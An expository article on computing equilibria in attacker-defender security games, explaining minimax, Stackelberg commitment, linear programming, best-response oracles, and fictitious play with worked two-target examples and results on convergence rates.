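# Self-play and fictitious play for computing equilibria in attacker-defender security games

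## Security games and what it means to solve one

A security game is a game-theoretic model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or inspectors to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses what to strike. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used security games since 2007 to place road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used them to assign armed marshals to commercial flights. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes both systems. Solving a security game means finding an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

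Linear programming solves small games exactly. It fails on large ones because it requires a list of every plan open to each side, and a defender with only ten guards can have trillions of plans. Self-play avoids this list by starting with a guess at each side's strategy and improving each against the other over many rounds. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is a form of self-play in which each side finds its best reply to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Under the right conditions, those averages approach an equilibrium.

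### Players, strategies and payoffs

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) introduced the model in its usual form in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*. The defender assigns resources, such as guards, dog teams or air marshals, to targets, and the attacker chooses one target. Each side's payoff, a number measuring how good the outcome is for that side, depends only on which target the attacker chose and whether a resource covered it. At one sample target, an attack without cover gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30, while an attack under cover gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10.

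A pure strategy for the attacker is a choice of one target, and a pure strategy for the defender is a full assignment of resources. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one at random. Defenders need mixed strategies because an attacker who has watched a fixed patrol knows which targets are unprotected. The defender's mixed strategy gives each target a coverage, the probability that some resource protects it. If one patrol covers targets 1 and 2 and another covers targets 2 and 3, as in an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a defender who chooses between the patrols with equal probability covers target 2 with probability 1 and each of the others with probability 1/2.

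In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) gives ticket inspection on a metro as a good example: the operator gains the fine that a caught passenger pays and loses the fare that an uncaught one saves. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not sum to zero. The sample target above is general-sum, and so, according to Korzhyk and colleagues, are the games behind the airport and air-marshal systems. Zero-sum games are much simpler because a single payoff table describes them completely.

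That table, the payoff matrix, has a row for each pure strategy of the defender and a column for each pure strategy of the attacker. The entry aᵢⱼ in row i and column j is the amount the attacker gains and the defender loses when they play those strategies. If the defender plays row i with probability xᵢ and the attacker plays column j with probability yⱼ, the attacker's expected gain is the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over all i and j.

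A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. At least one pure strategy is always a best response, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and so cannot exceed the largest of them. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

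### Two targets and one guard

A very small game shows how this works. There are two targets and one guard. Target 1 is worth 3 to the attacker and target 2 is worth 1, an attack on a guarded target yields 0, and the game is zero-sum. The attacker's payoffs are:

| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard target 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard target 2 | 3 | 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the guard always stands at target 1, the attacker takes target 2. The guard would then do better at target 2, the attacker would then do better at target 1, and so on, so both players have to mix in equilibrium.

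Let the defender guard target 1 with probability p and target 2 with probability 1 − p. An attack on target 1 succeeds only when the guard is at target 2, so it earns 3(1 − p) on average. An attack on target 2 earns p on average. The attacker chooses the target with the larger average payoff, so the defender chooses p to make that larger payoff as small as possible. As p rises, 3(1 − p) falls and p grows, so the larger payoff is smallest when the two are equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4, and either attack then earns 3/4 on average.

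The attacker's strategy can be found the same way. Suppose the attacker chooses target 1 with probability q. The defender then concedes 1 − q on average by guarding target 1 and 3q by guarding target 2. The defender will choose the smaller amount, so the attacker wants to make that amount as large as possible. This happens when the two are equal. Setting 1 − q = 3q gives q = 1/4, and the defender concedes 3/4 either way.

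In equilibrium, the defender guards target 1 with probability 3/4, the attacker attacks it with probability 1/4, and the attacker's expected gain is 3/4. The attacker mostly picks the less valuable target because, if it attacked target 1 more often, the defender would always guard target 1 and the attacker would gain less than 3/4 on average. Adding a third target worth 1/2 would not change these numbers, because the defender could leave it unguarded and the attacker would still gain only 1/2 by attacking it.

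The values 3 and 1 are assumed, and an equilibrium is only as good as the payoffs used to compute it. Outsiders can reconstruct patrol routes from maps but rarely learn how much an agency values each target. *GUARD* (2025), a collection of test games for equilibrium algorithms, therefore uses payoffs built from open data.

### The value of a game and the distance from equilibrium

Both calculations arrived at 3/4, and that was bound to happen. The defender can choose a mix that limits the attacker's expected gain to some number, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can choose a mix that secures at least some number, whatever the defender does. The amount the attacker can secure cannot exceed the limit the defender can impose. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game the best limit and the best secured amount are equal:

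minₓ maxⱼ Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ = max_y minᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ = v

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. As *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains, it follows that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each side's strategy achieves that side's best guarantee. All equilibria of such a game therefore give the same expected payoffs, which Nash noted is not true of games in general. They are also interchangeable, so a defender's strategy from one equilibrium and an attacker's strategy from another still form an equilibrium. The defender can therefore use any equilibrium strategy the computer finds, even if the attacker's strategy comes from a different equilibrium.

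Iterative methods usually stop a little short of equilibrium, so their users need a measure of the distance that remains. Exploitability is the attacker's best payoff against the defender's mix, minus the least that the defender can concede against the attacker's mix:

E(x, y) = maxⱼ Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ − minᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ

Adding and subtracting the payoff that x and y produce splits E into two parts: what the attacker could gain by switching to a best response, and what the defender could save by doing the same. Neither part can be negative. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) calls E by its other common name, the duality gap, and proves that it is zero exactly when x and y form a Nash equilibrium. The paper also proves that if E is at most δ, neither player can gain more than δ by switching.

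In the two-target game, suppose both players toss a fair coin, so that p = q = 1/2. The attacker's best reply is target 1, which earns 3/2. The defender's best reply is to guard target 1, which concedes 1/2. The exploitability E is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. The true value, v = 3/4, lies between the two payoffs, as it must for any pair of strategies. The defender's worst-case loss therefore exceeds v by at most E, and we can calculate E without knowing v. For these reasons, *Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes the gap as a computable certificate of near-optimality.

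Exploitability, however, depends on both players' strategies. If the defender plays the optimal p = 3/4 while the attacker still chooses by coin toss, E is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, all of it due to the attacker's mistake. A positive value can therefore make the defender's strategy look worse than it is.

Fasoulakis and colleagues also show that the gap is convex, so the average of two pairs of strategies has an exploitability no higher than the average of theirs. This is relevant to fictitious play, whose central step is averaging. For example, the pair with the guard at target 1 and the attacker at target 2 has exploitability 1, and the opposite pair has exploitability 3. Averaging them gives the pair in which each player picks a target by a fair coin toss, which has exploitability 1, below the bound of 2.

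### Defenders who commit first

Researchers usually compute Stackelberg strategies for security games rather than Nash equilibria (Conitzer 2026, *Open problem*). A Nash equilibrium describes players who choose at the same time, whereas in a Stackelberg game one player moves first. The defender, as leader, commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker, as follower, observes it and plays a best response. This model suits patrols that run day after day, because an attacker who watches them for long enough learns how often each target has a guard, though not where the guard will be on the day of the attack. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the defender's best mixed strategy under these rules and the attacker's reply, assuming that an attacker with several equally good replies picks the one that is best for the defender.

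The assumption that the attacker observes the defender's strategy does not always hold, because some attackers do little surveillance and some defenses, such as plainclothes police, are hard to observe. Xu argues that a simultaneous-move game, with Nash equilibrium as its solution, is the better model in these cases.

In a zero-sum game, the defender's optimal mix is the same whether or not the attacker knows it before choosing a target. A defender who commits to a mix x expects the attacker to take the column with the highest payoff against x, so the best commitment is the x that minimizes this payoff. This is the left-hand side of the minimax theorem, and the x that achieves it is also the defender's Nash strategy. The tie-breaking rule does not matter either, since replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. Conitzer (2016) writes that committing to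 an optimal mix in such a game does not "hurt (or help) one bit". In the two-target game, a defender who announces the 3/4 mix loses 3/4 whether or not the attacker has heard the announcement.

The result is different if the defender commits to a pure strategy. A guard known to stand at target 1 every day concedes 1, and a guard known to stand at target 2 concedes 3. In general-sum games, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies can differ even when the defender mixes.

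Any method that finds a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum security game therefore also gives the defender an optimal strategy to commit to. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker who has watched the 3/4 patrol expects the same payoff from either target and has no reason to choose target 1 exactly one time in four.

### The exact solution and where it runs out

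A linear program is a problem of making a weighted sum of variables as large or as small as possible, subject to constraints that are themselves weighted sums. Finding the defender's best mix is such a problem. The variables are the probabilities xᵢ and a number v, the most that the attacker can gain. The program minimizes v, with one constraint for each target to ensure that attacking it earns no more than v. For the two-target game it reads:

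minimize v, subject to 3x₂ ≤ v, x₁ ≤ v, x₁ + x₂ = 1, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0

The constraints give x₁ ≤ v and x₂ ≤ v/3, so 1 = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4v/3, and v is at least 3/4. Since v equals 3/4 only when x₁ = 3/4 and x₂ = 1/4, the equilibrium strategy found above is the defender's only optimal strategy.

Every linear program has a dual, and here the dual is the attacker's problem of maximizing the guaranteed gain. The two problems always have the same optimal value, and von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, derives the minimax theorem from that fact in a few lines. In October 1947, George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own minimax theorem.

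Computers solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, so this method is the exact baseline for any game that fits in memory. But the program can become too large, because it needs a variable for every pure strategy of the defender. Kiekintveld and colleagues compare the canine patrols at Los Angeles airport, which had roughly 800 possible assignments, with ten guards over 100 targets, which have about 1.7 × 10¹³. Storing one eight-byte number for each assignment in the second case would take about 140 terabytes, not counting the payoffs.

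When the guards are identical and each can go anywhere, 100 coverage probabilities, one per target, can replace the trillions of assignments, because payoffs depend only on coverage. Kiekintveld and colleagues built their faster algorithms on this idea. It is harder to use when patrols have to follow routes or marshals have to fly tours that bring them home, because it is not obvious which coverage probabilities a real schedule can achieve.

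### What an iterative method needs instead

An iterative method uses an oracle for each player instead of writing down the matrix. An oracle is a subroutine that takes the opponent's current mix and returns a best response. In the game with 100 targets, the attacker's oracle computes 100 expected payoffs and picks the largest. The defender's oracle multiplies each target's value by the probability that the attacker chooses it, then sends the ten guards to the ten targets with the highest products. Sorting 100 numbers takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second, and neither oracle enumerates the 1.7 × 10¹³ assignments.

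*Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) gives a more striking example. Someone has hidden an explosive device in one of n boxes, each with its own opening cost, and a searcher opens them one at a time until finding it. The searcher's pure strategies are the possible orders, and with 20 boxes there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Yet the best reply to any hiding strategy is easy to find. The searcher divides the probability that each box holds the device by the cost of opening it, then opens the boxes in descending order of that ratio.

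A program can also store a mixed strategy compactly, as a list of the pure strategies used so far with a weight for each. Xu shows that in a game with n targets, some optimal defender strategy mixes at most n + 1 assignments, so 101 of the 1.7 × 10¹³ assignments in the large game are enough if one can find the right ones. The oracles also measure progress, because the payoffs of the two best responses are the two terms of the exploitability formula.

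The difficulty of solving a game then depends on how hard the best response is to compute, and small changes to the game can make it much harder. Hellerstein and colleagues, for example, knew of no efficient way to find the searcher's best order when two devices are hidden in the boxes instead of one, and they listed the question as an open problem.

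## Replying to the last move and replying to the average

An oracle returns the best reply to any mix, but a self-play method must also choose which mix the oracle replies to in each round. It can use the opponent's last move or, as in fictitious play, the average of the opponent's past moves. In the two-target game, this choice determines whether the method ever approaches equilibrium.

### Replying to the latest move

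Economists call the simpler procedure Cournot adjustment, after Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described two firms that each set their output as the best reply to the rival's output in the previous period. Cournot noted that this process reaches the Nash equilibrium in some markets with two firms, according to the glossary entry *Cournot Learning* (2005). Both players adjust at once in the simultaneous version and take turns in the sequential one, according to lecture slides from Heidelberg University. The same slides state that players who reach a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is its only best response, stay there.

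The two-target game has no such resting place. Oracles return pure strategies, and no pair of pure strategies in that game is an equilibrium, so at least one side always has a reason to move. Starting with both the attack and the guard at target 1, and with both sides moving at once, the process runs as follows:

| Round | Attack | Guard | Attacker's gain | Side that wants to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
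| 1 | target 1 | target 1 | 0 | attacker |
| 2 | target 2 | target 1 | 1 | defender |
| 3 | target 2 | target 2 | 0 | attacker |
| 4 | target 1 | target 2 | 3 | defender |

In round 5 the guard returns to target 1, the attacker stays there, and the cycle begins again. If the players took turns, they would pass through the same four pairs in the same order, because only one side wants to change in each pair.

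Averaging over the cycle does not produce an equilibrium. Each side spends half its time at each target, so the average is the pair of 50-50 strategies shown earlier to have an exploitability of 1. Further rounds do not improve it, because every cycle adds the same four moves.

The averages are wrong because a reply to a single move depends on which target is unguarded, not on how much the targets are worth. If target 1 were worth 1,000 instead of 3, the attacker would still go to the unguarded target, the guard would still follow, and the cycle would be the same. A defender who copied its 50/50 average would lose 500 on average to an attack on target 1, while the best mix, which guards target 1 with probability 1000/1001, loses just under 1. Neural networks that train only against each other's latest version can cycle in a similar way.

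### Brown's method

George W. Brown proposed the alternative in a short RAND Corporation report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), and in a 1951 book chapter that gave fictitious play its name. The Heidelberg slides quote the chapter's stated purpose: "a simple iterative method for approximating to solutions of discrete zero-sum games".

The method needs a count of how often each side has used each pure strategy. Suppose that after t rounds the defender has used row i of the payoff matrix nᵢ times and the attacker has used column j mⱼ times. From these counts come two sets of running totals:

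Sⱼ = Σᵢ nᵢaᵢⱼ and Cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼmⱼ

Sⱼ is what the attacker would have gained by choosing column j in every round so far, against the rows the defender used. Cᵢ is what the defender would have conceded by choosing row i in every round, against the columns the attacker used. In the next round the attacker plays the column with the largest S, the defender plays the row with the smallest C, and the counts for that column and row go up by one.

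Dividing all the totals by t does not change which is largest or smallest. The attacker's choice is therefore a best response to the mixed strategy x = n/t, which gives each row a probability equal to the share of rounds in which the defender used it. Likewise, the defender's choice is a best response to y = m/t. The method outputs x and y, which are called the empirical strategies.

Each round takes little arithmetic because the program adds one row of the matrix to the attacker's totals and one column to the defender's, without going back over the history.

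The same update can also be written as a running average. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, put it in this form, which for the defender reads:

xₜ₊₁ = (t/(t+1)) xₜ + (1/(t+1)) e

Here e is the pure strategy the defender has just chosen, and 1/(t+1) is the step size, or the weight given to the newest choice. A step size of 1 in every round would discard all earlier choices and turn the method into Cournot adjustment. In fictitious play, the tenth choice makes up a tenth of the average and the hundredth makes up a hundredth, so a single choice soon has too little weight to swing the opponent's reply back and forth.

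The totals also show how far the method has come, because they contain both terms of the exploitability formula. The largest S divided by t is an upper bound on the value v, and the smallest C divided by t is a lower bound:

E = (maxⱼ Sⱼ − minᵢ Cᵢ)/t

These bounds hold after every round. UCLA's *Approximating the Solution* explains that a user can therefore stop at any time and know how accurate the answer is, whereas the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, gives an answer only when it finishes. Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) proved that both bounds converge to v in every finite zero-sum game.

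### Ten rounds by hand

In the two-target game, the attacker's total for target 1 is 3 times the number of rounds the guard has spent at target 2, and its total for target 2 is the number of rounds the guard has spent at target 1. The defender's total for guarding target 1 is the number of attacks on target 2, and its total for guarding target 2 is 3 times the number of attacks on target 1. Both sides move at once, and each breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered target. All totals are zero before round 1, so both sides start at target 1, as in the Cournot cycle. The totals and bounds below are for the end of each round.

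| Round | Attack | Guard | Attacker's totals (S₁, S₂) | Defender's totals (C₁, C₂) | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0, 5 | 4, 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
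| 7 | 2 | 2 | 6, 5 | 6, 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 9, 5 | 6, 6 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 9, 6 | 6, 9 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 9, 7 | 6, 12 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The first two rounds match the Cournot cycle. In round 3 the Cournot guard follows the attacker to target 2, but here the guard stays at target 1, because one attack on target 1 counts as much in the totals as three attacks on target 2. The guard moves only in round 6, after four attacks on target 2. Weighting the attacks by the targets' worth pulls the averages toward the right proportions.

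After ten rounds, the attacker has chosen target 1 four times and target 2 six times, so its empirical strategy is (0.4, 0.6), compared with (0.25, 0.75) at equilibrium. The guard has spent seven rounds at target 1 and three at target 2, so its empirical strategy is (0.7, 0.3), compared with (0.75, 0.25) at equilibrium. These strategies bound the value of the game between 0.6 and 0.9. The true value is 0.75, and the exploitability, which is the gap between the bounds, is 0.3.

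The exploitability falls to 0.25 in round 4, climbs to 0.43 in round 7 and is still above its round 4 level at the end. A user can get a better pair of strategies from the same run by keeping the average with the best bound on each side, because the upper bound depends only on the defender's average and the lower bound only on the attacker's. Round 6 gives the best upper bound, 0.83, with a defender who guards target 1 five-sixths of the time. Round 4 gives the best lower bound, 0.75, with an attacker who strikes target 1 a quarter of the time. Together, these two averages have an exploitability of only 0.08.

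### Turns and ties

In most textbooks, the players in fictitious play update simultaneously. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) points out that Brown had them update in turn and mentioned simultaneous updating only as a minor variant. Later authors gradually moved to the simultaneous version, which treats both players alike and is easier to analyze. Robinson's theorem covers both versions, and she remarked that the alternating one seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

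The two-target game supports her claim. Suppose the attacker starts at target 1 and the guard always replies to counts that include the current attack. After ten rounds the attack counts are again 4 and 6, but the guard counts are 8 and 2, and the exploitability is 0.2 instead of 0.3. The attacker's average is exactly optimal after round 4 and the guard's after round 8, when the best lower and upper bounds meet at 0.75 and the game is solved. The simultaneous run solves it in round 12. Exact solutions like these occur only in very small games, and Robinson noted that the bounds may never meet. UCLA's notes include an exercise that reaches the exact solution after four steps, with a warning not to expect this again.

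The rule for ties also changes the path. If ties after round 1 went to the higher-numbered target, the guard would leave target 1 one round sooner, and after ten rounds the attacker would have struck each target five times, for an exploitability of 0.4. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, isolates the effect with two strategies that always tie, which in a security game could be two patrols that cover the same targets. Always choosing the lower-numbered patrol means never using the other, while choosing at random uses each about half the time. Moon also builds a rule that switches patrols whenever the share of one reaches a fixed upper or lower limit, so the share moves back and forth between the limits forever. This doesn't hurt the defender, because the patrols are interchangeable. Play approaches equilibrium in the long run under any tie-breaking rule,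 though some rules can make convergence very slow.

### Why the defender deploys the average

To use the result, a defender picks one of the past rounds at random and sends the guard wherever the guard stood in that round. After the ten rounds above, the guard covers target 1 with probability 0.7 and target 2 with probability 0.3. By the upper bound, no attack earns more than 0.9 on average, even if the attacker knows these probabilities.

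The guard's latest choice has no such guarantee, because it is a pure strategy and concedes 1 or 3 to an attacker who can predict it. It also doesn't improve with more rounds. As the counts grow, each new round shifts the totals by a smaller proportion, so the players take longer to switch. In the simultaneous run, the guard stays at target 1 from round 9 to round 29. A real guard who followed the program's choices day by day would leave target 2 open for three weeks.

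Even a guard whose long-run frequencies are exactly right can lose badly if the order is predictable. An exercise in UCLA's notes shows this with a slightly different matrix, and the argument also applies to the two-target game. If the guard moves by fictitious play, replying each day to the attacker's record, and the attacker knows it, the attacker can compute the guard's next position and strike the other target. Whenever the guard is at target 1, the attacker takes target 2, which adds 1 to the defender's total C₁. After three attacks C₁ overtakes C₂, the guard moves to target 2, and the attacker takes target 1, which adds 3 to C₂ and sends the guard back. The pattern repeats every four days, with three attacks on target 2 and one on target 1.

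The guard therefore stands at target 1 on exactly three days in four, which is the equilibrium proportion. Yet the attacker gains 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 every four days, or 3/2 a day, which is twice the value of the game. If the guard kept the same proportions but drew each day's position independently at random, the same attacker would gain only 3/4 a day.

### What is fictitious about it

Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, trace the name "fictitious play" to the fact that either player could simulate the whole procedure without the game taking place. In a security application, the defender's computer simulates both players, so no real attack is needed. The simulated attacker is a best-response routine that runs on the payoffs the defender has supplied.

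Economists later turned the method into a theory of how people learn when they meet the same opponent repeatedly, and Liu and Halpern use it this way. In their game, a ranger and a poacher choose among several sites. The poacher loses 1 if the ranger is at the same site, and otherwise gains the probability that a rhino is there. Each simulated player remembers a limited number M of the opponent's past visits and replies to their frequencies. Players with large memories came to play the Nash equilibrium. Those with small memories moved toward visiting sites in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino, as did most of the people who played the poacher online. A player who remembered only the latest visit would be using Cournot adjustment.

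Real repeated play also requires each side to see what the other did. In a simulation this information is always available, because the program makes both sides' choices.

### Following the leader

Fictitious play also appears in online learning, the study of how to choose well over many rounds when the payoffs become known only after each choice. The standard measure of performance is regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds and what the learner actually earned. One simple rule, called follow the leader, is to play whichever action has the best total so far. S and C record these totals, so fictitious play is both players independently following the leader, as *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) describes it.

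Exploitability can also be expressed in terms of regret. Let G be the attacker's actual gain over t rounds of self-play. The attacker's regret is max S − G and the defender's is G − min C. G cancels when the two are added, leaving max S − min C, which is t times the exploitability of the averages. In the ten-round run, the attacker gained 7 but would have gained 9 by always attacking target 1, so its regret is 2. The defender conceded 7 but would have conceded 6 by always guarding target 1, so its regret is 1. Dividing the combined regret of 3 by ten rounds gives the exploitability of 0.3 in the table. The averages approach equilibrium exactly when the combined regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

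Follow the leader can do badly against an opponent who sets out to exploit it. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, note that fictitious play can then have linear regret, meaning regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, the guard whose moves the attacker could predict conceded 6 every four days. Standing at either target throughout would have conceded 3, so the guard's regret grows by 3 every four days. In self-play, the opponent also follows the leader, replying to the record of past moves without anticipating the next one. Robinson's theorem implies that the players' combined regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

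Online-learning methods designed for hostile opponents avoid the problem by smoothing the choice of action. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) mentions two families of methods that amount to smoothed versions of fictitious play. Follow the regularized leader adds a penalty that usually spreads the choice over several actions, and follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to the totals before picking the best action. With enough fresh noise each day, the attacker could no longer predict the exploited guard's next position from the totals.

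## How fast fictitious play converges

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the exploitability of fictitious play goes to zero in every finite zero-sum game, but it does not give a rate. The number of rounds needed to bring it near zero ranges from about a hundred to more than any computer could finish, depending on the payoffs and, in some games, on how the players break ties.

A convergence rate of 1/√t means that exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times 1/√t, where the constant depends on the game but not on t.

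### Why the averages converge

The players' combined regret, max S − min C, is t times the exploitability, and in fictitious play it never falls. Suppose that in some round the defender's best reply is row i and the attacker's is column j. Playing them adds aᵢⱼ to the attacker's total for column j, which was the largest S, and to the defender's total for row i, which was the smallest C. So max S rises by at least aᵢⱼ and min C by at most aᵢⱼ, and the difference between them cannot shrink. It grows only if one of the two choices is no longer a best reply after the round, and then by no more than the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs in the game.

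Fictitious play converges faster when the players switch moves less often. In the two-target game, with both sides moving at once, play passes through the same four pairs of moves as Cournot adjustment, but each cycle is longer than the last. After the opening round, the first three cycles last 12, 36 and 72 rounds. They end in rounds 13, 49 and 121, when the players' combined regret is 4, 9 and 14, so regret grows roughly in proportion to √t, where t is the number of rounds. Exploitability first falls to 0.1 in round 140.

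Robinson proved convergence for all games by induction on their size. If each side has one strategy, the regret is always 0. For a larger game, she assumed that the theorem holds for every game made by deleting strategies from it, fixed a target exploitability ε, and divided the rounds into blocks of equal length L.

In some blocks, at least one strategy is never a best reply, so nobody plays it and the block is a stretch of fictitious play on a smaller game. By assumption, if L is large enough, the regret grows by at most εL/2 over such a block.

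In each remaining block, every strategy is a best reply at some moment. If a is the largest absolute payoff, a total changes by at most a per round, so a strategy that was a best reply during the block is at most 2aL behind the best one at the end. The average of the attacker's totals, weighted by how often the attacker has used each column, equals the average of the defender's totals, weighted by the defender's choices, because both equal t times the payoff of the two empirical strategies. The largest S is then at most 2aL above this common average, and the smallest C is at most 2aL below it. The regret is therefore at most 4aL, however long the game has run.

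At the end of the latest block in which every strategy was a best response at least once, the regret was at most 4aL. It has since grown by at most ε/2 per round. Ignoring any unfinished last block, the exploitability after t rounds is therefore at most 4aL/t + ε/2, which is below ε once t exceeds 8aL/ε.

Shapiro used this last step to derive a convergence rate in 1958. Each additional strategy multiplies the number of rounds needed to reach exploitability ε by a factor proportional to 1/ε. Reducing an m-by-n game to a single strategy on each side takes m + n − 2 deletions, so the number of rounds needed is at most proportional to (1/ε)^(m+n−2). Equivalently, exploitability after t rounds falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)).

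For the two-target game this bound is 1/√t, in line with the run above. For larger games it is nearly useless. With ten strategies on each side the exponent is 1/18, so the bound guarantees an exploitability of 0.1 only after 10¹⁸ rounds, ignoring constants. At a million rounds per second, that would take about 32,000 years.

### Karlin's conjecture

*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gives a counterexample to Samuel Karlin's 1959 conjecture that fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/√t in every game. The counterexample corresponds to a simple security game. The paper also lists evidence for the conjecture. Close relatives of fictitious play, such as follow the perturbed leader, achieve 1/√t, and a continuous-time version converges even faster.

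Suppose there are n targets and n − 1 guards, so that the defender must leave exactly one target unguarded. A pure strategy for the defender is then just the choice of which target to leave open. An attack succeeds only on the open target. With three targets worth 3, 1 and 1/2, the attacker's payoffs are:

| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 | Attack target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave target 1 open | 3 | 0 | 0 |
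| Leave target 2 open | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave target 3 open | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Such a matrix is diagonal, meaning every entry off the main diagonal is zero. The two-target game is the case n = 2 with its rows swapped. In equilibrium the defender leaves each target open with probability proportional to 1 divided by its worth. Here those probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and every attack earns 0.3. The attacker strikes the targets with the same probabilities.

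Adding the same number to every entry of a matrix does not change any best reply, so the analysis also covers an attacker who loses the same amount when caught at any target. It does not cover a defender who must leave two or more targets open, because each row then has several nonzero entries.

### How ties can slow the method down

Daskalakis and Pan took n targets, each worth 1, so the totals S and C count how often each target has been open and how often the attacker has struck it. The attacker strikes the target that has been open most often, and the defender opens the target with the fewest attacks. Because the targets are worth the same, ties occur constantly, and Daskalakis and Pan break each one in whatever way slows convergence.

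Even with two targets, fictitious play can follow a run that converges only at the slow rate of 1/√t. With three targets, suppose that each has been attacked P times and that target 3, the one most often open, has been open P + G times. The players' combined regret is then G. For the next 3G rounds, the attacker strikes target 3 while the defender leaves either target 1 or target 2 open, until all three have been open equally often. Target 3 now has 3G more attacks than each of the others, so the defender keeps it guarded. For the next 6G rounds, the players contest only targets 1 and 2, following the slow two-target run until all three targets have been attacked equally often.

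The cycle lasts 9G rounds and adds regret of order √G. Regret after t rounds is therefore of order t^(2/3), so exploitability falls as t^(−1/3). Nesting the three-target run inside a four-target game gives t^(−1/4), and repeating the nesting gives t^(−1/n) for n targets. At this rate, a game with ten equal targets would take 10¹⁰ rounds to reach an exploitability of 0.1.

Code that picks a maximum usually breaks ties by taking the entry with the lowest index. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved Karlin's conjectured rate for rules like this one, where each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority. In any game with a positive diagonal matrix, exploitability after t rounds is then at most a constant times w/√t, where w is the highest target value. The bound does not depend on the number of targets.

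The proof divides play into alternating phases. In a sync phase, the attacker strikes the open target and succeeds round after round. Eventually the defender guards that target and opens another. This starts a split phase, in which the attacker keeps striking the newly guarded target. When the attacker moves to the open target, the next sync phase begins. A fixed tie-breaking order ensures that the phases always alternate. Each pair of phases adds at most a constant to the regret, and its length is at least proportional to the regret accumulated so far. If each pair adds 1, the pairs last at least 1, 2, 3 rounds and so on, so it takes at least about s²/2 rounds to build up a regret of s. The regret after t rounds therefore grows no faster than √t.

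They also proved a matching lower bound for equal targets, so the 1/√t rate is tight in that case. Daskalakis and Pan had seen the same rate in preliminary simulations, both in their own slow-converging games with ties broken at random and in games with random payoffs.

Rock-paper-scissors is the other family of games with a proven convergence rate. Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed that fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/√t in weighted versions of the game with any number of strategies. The result requires both players to start from the same strategy, but it holds for any tie-breaking rule.

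### Slow games without ties

These results left open a weaker form of Karlin's conjecture, in which the tie-breaking rule is fixed or no ties occur. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this form with a game in which each player has ten strategies. Fictitious play on this game converges at a rate of t^(−1/3), and the only tie is in the first round, when every strategy's total payoff is still zero.

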